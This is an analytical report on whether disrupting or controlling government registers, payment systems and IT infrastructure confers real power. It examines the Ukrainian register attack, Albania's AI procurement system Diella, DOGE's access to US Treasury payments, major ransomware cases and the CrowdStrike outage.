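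Cancelling ration cards did more damage to individual families. Jharkhand cancelled many cards between 2016 and 2018 to remove "ghost" beneficiaries, but the same research found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards had belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire. A clerk could easily cancel a family's card on a computer, and the dealer would then turn the family away. Unlike a bank or a shipping company, the family had little means of getting the mistake corrected.

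The deletions that the state ordered from its database in Jharkhand had immediate and sometimes lasting effects on people, because dealers and officials treated the list as the state's decision. An intruder who changed the list might get the same result for a while, but the state could restore it as soon as it wanted to.

Fingerprint checks worked differently in an earlier programme in Andhra Pradesh, which used biometric cards to pay pensioners and rural workers. In an overview of their research on biometric identification, Muralidharan and colleagues report that leakage fell and people generally received more, partly because officials could still pay someone who had no card.

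### The attack on Ukraine's registers

On 19 December 2024 hackers attacked the registers of Ukraine's justice ministry, which manages around 60 state databases. The authorities suspected Russian military intelligence, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. Ukrainians use these databases to prove who owns a flat, who runs a company and who is married. Many services in Diia, the government's phone app, depended on them and stopped as well.

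Property was hit hardest. According to *Ukraine*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on real estate without access to the register, so most transactions had to wait. Everyday ownership was affected much less, because people could go on living in their homes and paying rent without consulting the register.

The ministry first restored the registers that notaries needed most. The civil registry, which records births, marriages and deaths, followed on 4 January, and the company register was fully working on 10 January (Volokita, 2025, *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register*). The property register was among the last to return, on 20 January, a month after the attack. Notaries had carried on with some work in the meantime, and the ministry planned to record it within five business days, according to Ukrinform's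 *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*.

Estonian law lets an official record a birth or marriage on paper if the population register is unavailable, and the entry takes effect when the official signs it.

Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* reported that the justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said no data had been lost. A pro-Russian group had claimed to have deleted the databases and their backups, but the restoration suggests that at least one good copy survived.

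There is no public report that a false entry changed who owned anything. This is only moderately reassuring, since the ministry wanted to calm people and a few careful changes among millions of entries would be hard to find. But the attackers seem to have wanted to stop the registers, and a stoppage prompts people to check for damage, which makes a forged deed more likely to be found.

Criminals have stolen Ukrainian farms and companies through the registers, usually with local help. Typically, a bribed or careless notary or registrar records a false owner, who sends guards to occupy the office or harvest the wheat. The real owner can ask the justice ministry or a court to cancel the entry, but the wheat may be gone by then, so how quickly the guards act matters at least as much as the forged record.

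### Who answers for Diella

A government could give software more authority. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Under Albania's constitution, however, ministers must be human. The president's decree did not list Diella among the ministers and made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", according to DW.

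Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, mostly because it found it had no power to review such provisions. But the judges said that using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026).

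The court published its full reasoning a month later. It described Diella as a program without legal capacity, which the government uses to process data in public tenders. Diella has no rights of its own, and the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two dissenting judges would have struck out the provisions as unconstitutional.

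The opposition lost, but the ruling leaves responsibility with people. A builder who loses a contract because of Diella would presumably have to sue the public body that ran the tender. The actor Anila Bisha sued the Albanian government and a state-owned company over the use of her face and voice for Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

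Formal responsibility does not guarantee much supervision. If officials approved every recommendation without reading it, whoever controlled the software would in practice choose the winners. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over alleged tender rigging. Rama or a successor could still ignore the recommendations or turn the system off, so the software's influence would last only as long as they allowed it.

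### What gives a register entry its force

Lal Bihari, a farmer in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, discovered in the 1970s that official records listed him as dead. A relative had bribed an official to record his death and had taken over his land. It took him until 1994 to get the record corrected. He founded an association for other people in the same position.

The false entry lasted so long because the relative was there working the land, the officials did not want to admit the fraud, and Bihari was too poor to force a correction. A stranger abroad who added a false owner to the same register would have had no one there to work the land.

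A correct register entry can be useless if nobody enforces it. Ukraine's property register still shows the owners of many flats in Mariupol, which Russia captured in 2022, and those entries remain valid under Ukrainian law. But the occupation authorities use their own register, and the police in Mariupol will not act on the Ukrainian one. The authorities have declared many flats "ownerless" and given some to other people.

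A false entry in a register could do lasting harm if honest people rely on it before anyone notices. In Estonia, a buyer who trusts the land register in good faith generally keeps the property, even if the register was wrong. A thief who got a false entry and sold the house quickly could therefore leave the real owner with only a claim for money. The thief would need to get past a notary, and probably could not repeat the theft many times before somebody saw a pattern.

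Large changes would attract attention much sooner. If an intruder reassigned ownership of every home in Tartu, Estonia's second-largest city, tens of thousands of households would stay in their homes and call the authorities. Judges and police would have no reason to evict them. The authorities would probably suspend the register and restore an older copy, and the lasting damage would be much like that in Ukraine, where nobody could sell a house for a few weeks.

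## Access to the US Treasury's payment systems in 2025

People from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new organisation whose public face was Elon Musk, entered the US Treasury's payment systems in January 2025. President Trump had ordered agencies to open their software to DOGE, and the Treasury secretary approved a plan for doing so. The case is a good test of how much power people with political backing can gain through a state's payment software.

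The people given access to the systems got a lot of information, but the court record shows only one batch of payments stopped with the help of the software. The large changes to federal spending that year came from directives, dismissals, appointments and cancelled contracts.

### How the government pays a bill

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes payments for more than 250 federal bodies. In fiscal year 2025 it made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion, more than 88% of all federal payments, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

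Suppose a veterans' hospital owes a supplier $40,000 for beds. The Department of Veterans Affairs sends the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service a payment file with the supplier's name and bank details. The file arrives in a "landing zone", where software compares it with lists of doubtful payees, and the bureau reports any problem to the department. If the department wants to go ahead, one of its employees enters the payment in a program called the Secure Payment System and a second, the certifying officer, checks and approves it. The bureau then pays the supplier, usually by an electronic transfer through the Federal Reserve.

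The Treasury therefore runs the software, but the agencies decide what to pay. Certifying officers must make sure each payment is legal and correct, and can be legally required to repay a wrong one themselves. In *Brief for State Appellees*, written for the 19 states that sued over DOGE's access, Underwood, Murdukhayeva and colleagues (2026) argue that the bureau must make a payment once the agency has confirmed it.

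### Sixteen days inside

DOGE's request had already met resistance. David Lebryk, the Treasury's top career official, had refused to give Trump's transition team access to payment data, according to press reports quoted in a letter from two Democratic senators to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Warren and Wyden, 2026). Lebryk left at the end of January. According to the same reports, Bessent helped push him out.

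The Treasury's DOGE team at first consisted of Thomas Krause, who continued to run a large software company, and Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for several of Musk's companies. FindLaw's *State of New York v. Trump*, which reproduces a February 2025 court ruling, describes their access. Elez got a monitored laptop and copies of the source code, which he could edit without affecting the live systems. He was supposed to have read-only access to live payment data. Krause could watch staff who had access as they worked.

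On 31 January an administrator mistakenly gave Elez's account permission to change and delete data in the Secure Payment System. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces the error in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) to the access request, which had switched between read-only and full access and asked for full access in its last version. Staff corrected the permission the next day.

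The account could have altered payment amounts while the error lasted, but Elez did not yet have the login details. Bureau staff guided him through his first session on the system on 5 February, and GAO found no changes to the data. Officials had originally told the court that the error was still there on 5 February. GAO's dates come from the account logs, so they are probably more reliable.

Elez did break the rules in another way when he emailed a spreadsheet of foreign aid payments to two DOGE staff at another agency on 30 January. The spreadsheet named more than 350 people, and the password was in the same email. The bureau's software did not block the message because it mostly looked for data leaving the government. Staff found the email only when they examined the laptop after Elez resigned on 6 February.

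Warren and Wyden write that this access lasted over a year, but GAO reports that the bureau removed it on the day Elez resigned. Nobody can fully list what Krause saw, because looking over someone's shoulder leaves no record under the viewer's name.

### What the courts changed

The 19 states sued on 7 February, mainly because the Treasury holds their bank details. A judge issued a temporary order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. On 21 February another judge, Jeannette Vargas, barred the Treasury from giving anyone connected with DOGE access to its payment records. She found that the Treasury had probably acted unlawfully by rushing the process, which she called "chaotic and haphazard".

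Vargas refused to stop the Treasury from building a process to halt payments, because the states had sued over the security of their data and she thought such a ban had little to do with that.

Judge Vargas later relaxed the order. On 11 April she allowed access to a new DOGE employee who had gone through the usual vetting and training. Her May ruling in *New York v. Trump* (Vargas, 2025) allowed access to four more and let the Treasury add others without asking her, provided they were properly trained, vetted and lawfully hired, and reported to Treasury officials. She declined to lift the order altogether, but did not want the court to act as the Treasury's "de facto human resources officer".

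The government appealed in July 2025. In March 2026 Underwood and colleagues asked the appeals court to dismiss the case as moot, because DOGE had disbanded in November 2025. A different appeals court lifted similar limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The court found that the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm.

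The court's orders thus kept all of DOGE's staff out of the payment systems for about two months, and Krause for more than three, until the Treasury followed its normal procedures for them. An outsider with a stolen password could not have regained access that way, because nobody would have vetted or hired them.

### What the software stopped

DOGE's team also tried to use the payment software to carry out policy. After Trump ordered a review of foreign aid, the team worked on a way to intercept payment files from USAID, the main foreign aid agency, in the landing zone. On 27 January the State Department decided to check USAID's files before they reached the Treasury, which made the team's process unnecessary. The process never interrupted a USAID payment.

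From 31 January the bureau looked for files with any of four account codes, which covered other payments that the order might affect. Staff searched by hand at first, and Elez then helped automate the search. The State Department received copies and decided what to do. The process flagged four files on 7 February, and the bureau paid all four that day. It flagged another on 10 February, and the State Department asked the bureau not to pay it.

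By the time of the February ruling, the process had stopped only that file. It depended on the bureau staff who ran it and on the State Department officials whose answer they accepted. It did not require Elez's access, since he had resigned before it stopped the file.

### Directives, dismissals and appointments

Other methods affected far more money:

| Method | What happened in 2025 | Who could do it |
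|---|---|---|
| Software | The bureau flagged five payment files and held one | Bureau staff, with the State Department deciding |
| Directive | The White House budget office ordered a government-wide spending freeze | The budget office |
| Dismissal | FEMA, the disaster relief agency, lost its chief financial officer and three other employees | Department leaders |
| Appointment | Krause took charge of the bureau | The Treasury |
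| Cancelling contracts | The State Department ended about 5,200 USAID contracts | Officials with authority over the contracts |

The spending freeze began with a memo in January 2025. A court blocked the freeze, and an appeals court upheld the block in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026). The budget office had withdrawn the memo by then, but the appeals court held that this did not end the dispute.

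Krause's appointment shows that an official can have authority over payment systems without access to their data. On 13 February he took over the duties of fiscal assistant secretary, the post Lebryk had held, and began to oversee the bureau. The court order barred him from its payment data until late May, so for more than three months he supervised the staff who ran the systems but could not see the data himself.

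Officials can cancel a contract without using the payment software. The supplier stops working and sends no more invoices, so there is nothing to certify. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had cancelled contracts that made up 83% of USAID's programmes. The government still owed money for work that suppliers had finished, and that month the Supreme Court left in place an order to pay nearly $2 billion of it.

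### The $80 million from New York City

On 4 February 2025 FEMA paid New York City about $80.5 million from a programme that Congress had funded to help cities shelter migrants. On 10 February Musk wrote that DOGE had discovered FEMA paying $59 million to luxury hotels in the city. The next day the government dismissed four FEMA employees and took the entire $80.5 million back from the city's bank account. The city's comptroller announced the loss on 12 February.

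The government used an ACH reversal on 11 February, the last of the five banking days in which a sender can pull back a payment. Reversals are meant for errors such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong payee, but FEMA had sent the approved amount to the right city.

FEMA gave a different legal basis in a letter about a week later. It cited federal grant rules that let an agency temporarily withhold money from a recipient that breaks the conditions of a grant, and said it was concerned about gang activity at a hotel that housed migrants. The city sued on 21 February. It argued that FEMA could not use a rule about withholding to seize money it had already paid, and that the city should have had notice and a chance to respond.

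On 5 March a federal judge, Jennifer Rearden, refused to order the immediate return of the money because the city had not shown irreparable harm. The sum was less than 0.1% of the city's annual budget. Her ruling did not settle who was entitled to the money. In April FEMA cancelled the city's grants under the programme, worth about $188 million.

DOGE's staff had no access to the Treasury's payment systems on 11 February because the temporary order had been in force for three days. Musk's post may well have prompted the withdrawal, but FEMA could carry it out because it had made the payment.

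Someone with stolen FEMA credentials might have been able to send the same instruction, but the money would have gone back to the Treasury, and FEMA would presumably have returned it once the city complained. When the city actually complained, the government wanted to keep the money. The thieves who stole a similar sum from Bangladesh Bank needed helpers in Manila to keep it.

### Oversight or a way round Congress

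The administration argues that it was supervising its own spending. In *Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, Tinio, Torrance and Clayton (2025) cite GAO's estimate that agencies have made about $2.7 trillion in improper payments since 2003. They call hiring new staff and giving them access to data "a routine internal management decision" that courts should not review. The Treasury's leaders had approved the work, and bureau staff had taken precautions.

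The inspector general's audit supports part of this argument. The bureau's software did not reject obviously invalid taxpayer numbers, such as nine identical digits. In two months it let through more than 560,000 payments with such numbers, worth about $23 billion. Nearly all came from the tax authority. An invalid number prevents the bureau from checking whether the payee owes the government money, but it does not mean the money went to the wrong person. The audit also found the controls generally adequate and found no evidence of fraud.

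Underwood and colleagues say DOGE wanted access so that it could automatically block payments on "ideologically motivated criteria". Congress decides what the government spends, and agencies certify the payments, so a filter at the Treasury could let the White House override both. Krause gave this reading some support when he told the court that his aims included helping agencies respond to executive orders that affect "spending priorities", as well as modernising the systems and finding fraud.

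The process caught files in the landing zone, before agencies had certified them, and the record contains no example of DOGE's team stopping a payment after certification. That weakens the claim that the team bypassed certification in practice. The critics' worry about Congress is stronger, because the government still fails to spend money that Congress provided when a payment never reaches a certifying officer.

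Vargas did not decide whether the administration could lawfully hold back such money, because the states' case was about their bank details. A 1974 law generally requires a president who wants to cancel spending to ask Congress. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money could expire before Congress acted. On 26 September, four days before the money was due to expire, the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion of it while the litigation continued.

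## Ransomware against Costa Rica, Ireland's health service and Change Healthcare

A ransomware gang can make an organisation's computers unusable, often all at once, and then offer to sell a way to restore them. Unlike the officials who held back federal money in 2025, it has no authority to choose which payments to stop. Between 2021 and 2024, gangs attacked Ireland's public health service, the government of Costa Rica and Change Healthcare, a company that handles much of American medical billing. Only Change Healthcare paid a ransom, and no gang gained any say in how its victim operated.

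### How the business works

In most gangs, developers write the software and run a website for publishing stolen files, while affiliates break into victims' networks in return for most of the ransom. Affiliates typically get in with a stolen password or a deceptive email and spend days or weeks copying files and looking for backups. They then encrypt the data so that nobody can read it without a key, and explain in a note where the victim can negotiate.

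Many gangs also threaten to publish the files they copied, and some no longer encrypt anything. SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026) reports that a group took 1.6 million files from a small American county. The group asked for $3 million and accepted $1 million after 28 days of negotiation.

A decryption key is worth only what it saves the victim. A manufacturer might lose $1 million a day while its systems are down, and need 30 days to rebuild them from backups or 20 days to restore them with the key, because decrypting thousands of machines is also slow. The key would then be worth at most $10 million, and less if it might not work. If the firm could rebuild from backups in 20 days anyway, the key would be worth almost nothing, even though the shutdown would still cost the firm $20 million.

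### Costa Rica, 2022

Conti, a gang based in Russia, spent about a week inside the network of Costa Rica's finance ministry in April 2022. A former official who helped lead the response told Q Costa Rica that by the early hours of 18 April the gang had encrypted files and disabled the digital tax service and the customs system. Customs officers went back to paper, containers piled up, and businesses reported losses of tens of millions of dollars a day. The ministry paid many public employees from an old payroll, so some teachers were underpaid. Conti also attacked the labour ministry, the science ministry and the weather service, among others.

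Conti demanded $10 million. The outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado, refused to pay and said the attack was an attempt to destabilise Costa Rica during a change of government, according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022). His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day. By then the treasury had been working by hand for almost three weeks, according to MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*.

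The gang published some of the stolen documents. In mid-May it doubled its demand to $20 million and announced that it now aimed to overthrow the government, according to Diálogo Américas' *Costa Rica Under Cyberattack by Russian Conti Gang*. It also urged Costa Ricans to take to the streets and demand that the government pay. Teachers protested over their missing wages, but there is no sign that anyone protested on the gang's behalf.

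Conti may not have meant its threat to bring down Costa Rica's government seriously. The gang had publicly backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February. Someone then leaked its internal chats, and victims' lawyers began to worry that paying it would break sanctions. The security firm AdvIntel argued that Conti's leaders were already closing it down and used the attack for publicity while members moved to other gangs. The case is therefore a weaker test of whether a determined group could bring down a government, though the paralysis was real.

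On 31 May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund switched off its digital patient records and postponed tens of thousands of appointments. It did not pay a ransom either. The finance ministry's tax and customs systems came back in June, about two months after the attack on the ministry.

Conti gained none of the power that the ministry temporarily lost. Companies still owed their taxes, and customs officers could release goods on paper because the law gave them that power. Police and courts continued to follow the elected government. Chaves served his full four-year term, and Laura Fernández, the successor he favoured, won the 2026 election.

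### Ireland, 2021

Conti had attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service, a year earlier. The HSE had more than 130,000 staff and 70,000 devices at about 4,000 sites. In March 2021 an employee opened an infected spreadsheet. The intruders explored the network for eight weeks and started encrypting it on 14 May. The HSE then switched off all its systems to stop the damage spreading.

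According to The Stack's summary of the official review, the attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services such as surgery and radiotherapy. Doctors and nurses worked with pen and paper, often without access to patients' earlier scans or test results. The HSE had no single person in charge of cybersecurity and no plan for recovering from an attack of this size.

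PwC's review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), records that the HSE and the government announced on the first day that they would not pay a ransom. Conti had reportedly asked for about $20 million. Six days later it handed over a working decryption key for free, while still threatening to publish patients' data. It never gave a convincing reason, though it may have feared police attention. The review found it unclear how much data the HSE would have lost without the key, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally.

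Even with a free decryption key, the HSE took more than four months to recover. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) reports that the HSE detected the intrusion in 57 days, against an average of 207 across organisations, and resolved it in 130 days, against an average of 70. The HSE deserves little credit for the faster detection, because the gang revealed the intrusion by encrypting the files.

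The HSE put the direct cost at roughly €100 million, and expected to spend several times as much over the following years on the improvements PwC recommended. PwC warned that the attack could have been much worse. The gang did not set out to destroy data, and did not disable medical devices or Covid vaccination systems.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

When an American hospital treats an insured patient, it sends the insurer a claim, often through an intermediary that checks the claim, forwards it and returns the insurer's answer. Change Healthcare, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, is the largest of these intermediaries, according to HealthExec's *Feds make it official*. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year, which made it a hub as this report uses the term.

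In February 2024, an affiliate of the ALPHV gang used a stolen password to log in to a Change system that did not require a second proof of identity. The affiliate copied files for nine days and encrypted the systems on 21 February. UnitedHealth disconnected Change from its customers, and claims processing stopped. HHS (2024), the US health department, said the attack posed a "direct threat to critically needed patient care".

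Most hospitals could still treat people but could not bill for it. In March, an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals found that 94% had suffered financially, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. The association's members had an interest in getting federal help, so the survey may overstate the damage a little. UnitedHealth lent hospitals and doctors around $9 billion to cover the gap. *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that most of the systems were working again by late April.

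UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, decided to pay $22 million in bitcoin, partly to protect patients' data. ALPHV's operators kept all the money and shut the gang down. The affiliate, who had expected a share, still had a copy of the data and took it to another gang, RansomHub, which demanded a second payment in April.

The Change Healthcare attack affected about 192.7 million people, more than half of the American population, according to *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million* (Becker's Hospital Review). UnitedHealth put its 2024 costs from the attack at around $3.1 billion, about 140 times the ransom the attackers collected.

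### Deaths and other harm to patients

The best statistical evidence on how ransomware affects patients comes from economists at the University of Minnesota, who used the records of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. They compared patients in hospitals under attack with patients in the same hospitals shortly before, and with patients in hospitals that were not attacked. Hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the share who died there rose from about 3% to about 4%. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

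That estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone whose ambulance had to go further. Attacks also strain nearby hospitals. A San Diego study covered two emergency departments close to a hospital group that ransomware disabled in May 2021. Ambulance arrivals at the two rose from 1,741 in the four weeks before the attack to 2,354 in the four weeks after it began. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, and the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31. The study had no comparison group in another city and measured crowding, not deaths.

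Investigators can rarely link a particular death to a particular attack. In 2020 a woman died after an ambulance could not take her to a Düsseldorf hospital whose computers were down, but prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In 2024 ransomware shut down a London hospital trust's testing company, and in 2025 the trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

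### Who still pays

Estimates of how many victims pay vary widely because they cover different groups. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports figures from Chainalysis, the tracing firm. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) uses cases from its subsidiary Coveware, which advises victims. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed organisations that had been attacked.

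| Source | Victims covered | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims worldwide | 28.8% |
| Veeam, second quarter of 2026 | All Coveware cases | 19% |
| Veeam, second quarter of 2026 | Cases with data theft but no encryption | 15% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Organisations with encrypted data | 48% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Local and state governments | 72% |

Coveware's clients have already hired specialists, who generally advise against paying, so its 19% payment rate is probably lower than the rate for all victims. The Sophos figure of 48% leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything. Local governments may pay more often because many have small technical staffs and poor backups, but survey results also depend on who responds.

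The fall in the share of victims who pay is clearer than the share itself. Chainalysis estimated that 78.9% paid in 2022 and 63.8% in 2024. Its estimate of total ransom payments fell by about 8% in 2025, to around $820 million, even though gangs claimed 50% more attacks. That total is about an eighth of the Binance theft and was spread over thousands of crimes. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the payment rate rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly 80% of victims still did not pay. The median payment was $400,000.

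Ransomware attacks have kept increasing, with a record 2,830 victims reported in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). Attacks on governments reportedly rose 91% in a year, to more than one a day (Kobie, 2026, *'No government entity, large or small, previously targeted or not, is immune'*).

Berlin found intruders in its network in August 2026 and disconnected its housing ministry and its ministry for transport and the environment. Their staff lost email and internet access, and some used telephones, text messages and fax instead (Antoniuk, 2026, *Berlin says it won't pay ransom after hackers steal government data*). The city could not pay housing benefit for days, according to ntv's *Berlin wird nach Hackerangriff erpresst* (2026).

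A gang called Rhysida said it had taken 5.79 terabytes of data from Berlin's government and put it up for auction at a starting price of 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million. The mayor, Kai Wegner, refused to pay, although the city was three weeks from an election. After the deadline passed, the hackers published hundreds of thousands of files (ntv's *Hacker veröffentlichen offenbar sicherheitskritische Daten*, 2026). These reportedly included employees' data and sensitive emergency plans (Coker's *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand*, 2026). By mid-October the city considered the acute danger to its administration over.

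Ransomware also disrupted Colombia's justice ministry that August, five days before a new president took office, according to SC Media's *Colombia's Ministry of Justice hit by ransomware attack* (2026). Gangs may time attacks for elections and handovers, when an embarrassed government might pay quickly. But there is more than one attack on a government every day, so some would fall near such dates by chance.

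### Why stopping a system rarely leads to running it

Encrypting a system makes it useless to the attacker as well as the victim. Conti had copies of Costa Rica's tax files, but it could not collect taxes or release containers. To do that, it would have had to keep the software working and stay hidden, as the Antwerp smugglers did. A ransom note also alerts the victim to an intruder, and the HSE, UnitedHealth and Berlin all cut off the affected systems soon after noticing one.

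When an organisation switches to paper, the people with the authority to make decisions still make them, but work is much slower, and paper suits some work better than others. A customs officer can clear a shipment with a form and a stamp, but a radiotherapy machine needs electronic treatment plans. This is probably why Ireland's hospitals cancelled treatment while Costa Rica's ports mostly suffered delays.

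Extortionists also make money by threatening harm they have not yet done. Once Rhysida had published Berlin's files, it had nothing left to sell the city. Encryption gives a gang a little longer to collect a ransom, since the victim loses money every day, but the decryption key becomes less valuable with every system the victim rebuilds.

A victim who pays also has to trust the gang. The victim can test a decryption key immediately, but nobody can verify that a gang has deleted its copies of stolen files. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) explains that when police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data that victims had paid the gang to delete. A political demand would require much more trust, because a government that changed a law to satisfy a gang could not know whether the gang would return a month later with another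 demand.

Paying a ransom is also easier than handing over political power. Witty could authorise UnitedHealth's $22 million payment himself, and the company carried on as before. A president could not hand over a government alone, because ministers, judges and soldiers would have to go along with it.

### When disruption can still coerce

Most of these attackers struck once and wanted money. An attacker who can come back can always make another threat, and so keeps some leverage after carrying one out. Albania is a useful test because the attackers had a political aim. The country hosts an exiled Iranian opposition group, and in July 2022 hackers working for Iran disabled many of its government websites and services. The opposition group postponed a large conference that month on the Albanian government's advice, though officials cited a threat of terrorism. In September Albania broke off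 diplomatic relations with Iran, and hackers attacked its border-control systems days later, but the exiles stayed in the country.

The attack on Albania may have got Iran a cancelled conference, but not the expulsion it wanted. A state that wants a policy changed has to let the victim work out who is asking, and the victim can then retaliate. Ordinary gangs avoid this problem because they can collect bitcoin anonymously.

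Disruption is more dangerous when the attacker also has an army. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on the morning of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and in December 2023 they took down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, for days. Neither attack forced Ukraine to make concessions, nor did years of missile strikes on its power stations, which did far more damage. But an army, unlike a ransomware gang, can use a few hours of confusion to take and hold ground.

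Serbia is the usual example of disruption that worked. NATO bombed it for 78 days in 1999, including its electricity grid, and Slobodan Milošević then withdrew his forces from Kosovo. Historians disagree about how much the bombing contributed, because Russia had also stopped supporting him and NATO was discussing a ground invasion.

Nobody has yet tried to keep a country's hospitals, payments and electricity down for months through network attacks alone. Costa Rica had two months to rebuild, with foreign help, and its power stayed on. If attackers could return every two weeks, a government might well make a small concession to stop them. Paper forms cannot replace electricity or clean water, so Costa Rica's experience is a poor guide to an attack on those.

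## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A software supplier has a way into all of its customers' computers, while a ransomware gang has to break into each victim's network. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, accidentally sent a faulty file to the machines it protects and crashed about 8.5 million of them. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the machines needed manual repair. Russian spies deliberately used a similar channel in 2020, through altered software from the company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organisations installed it, and the spies broke further into about a hundred of them.

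### Why one company could reach so many computers

Security software such as CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors a computer for signs of an attack and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each machine, needs to detect more than ordinary programs can, so it works partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can detect programs starting and files changing, and stop a malicious program immediately. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor also loads early when a computer starts, so that it is running before most malware.

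An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, while an error in the kernel stops the whole computer.

Security companies send updates constantly because attackers keep changing their methods. CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor, which contained program code, in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent smaller files specifying what suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company did not promise to release these files in stages, or to let customers choose when to take them, until after the outage.

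CrowdStrike regarded the smaller files as configuration data, which seemed less risky than code. Microsoft's certification programme tested each new version of the sensor with the files current at the time, so it did not cover files CrowdStrike sent out later.

### What the file did

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a function to the sensor to detect attackers abusing the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The function's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every file that used the function accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never looked it up.

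One of the new entries sent out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July required a particular value for the 21st item in a list. When the sensor tried to read that item, it accessed memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because the program was written for a list of 21 items.

The company withdrew the file at 05:27. Only Windows computers that received it in those 78 minutes were at risk. When the file went out, it was early afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York, so many American office computers were probably switched off. The same mistake at noon in New York might well have crashed more machines.

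Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute while the file was available. Microsoft later explained that the real number was higher, because the estimate relied on crash reports that customers had chosen to share. The damage was large because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations. According to Quartz, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use its software.

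The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted a quarter of these companies, including all of the airlines and about 75% of the top healthcare companies and banks. Healthcare companies lost the most, about $1.94 billion, followed by banks with $1.15 billion. The few airlines on the list lost $860 million, an average of $143 million each, which was the highest average of any industry. Gorelick (2024) reported that insurers expected to cover only a small part of the losses. Parametrix's estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies and public bodies, so the worldwide loss was larger.

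### Repairing the machines by hand

CrowdStrike could withdraw the file, but it could not easily fix computers remotely once they had crashed. When they restarted, they loaded the sensor early and usually crashed again before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each computer in recovery mode, delete the file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type in a long recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that were down too.

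However, some computers downloaded the correction in time after several restarts, and technicians could repair many rented cloud servers remotely. Parametrix found that industries relying on computers on their own premises suffered most (Yeni Şafak, 2024), and the remote repair of cloud servers probably explains why.

If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand people working for a year. Thousands of organisations shared the work, and Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help. By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were online again, and the remaining 1% was within the normal weekly variation.

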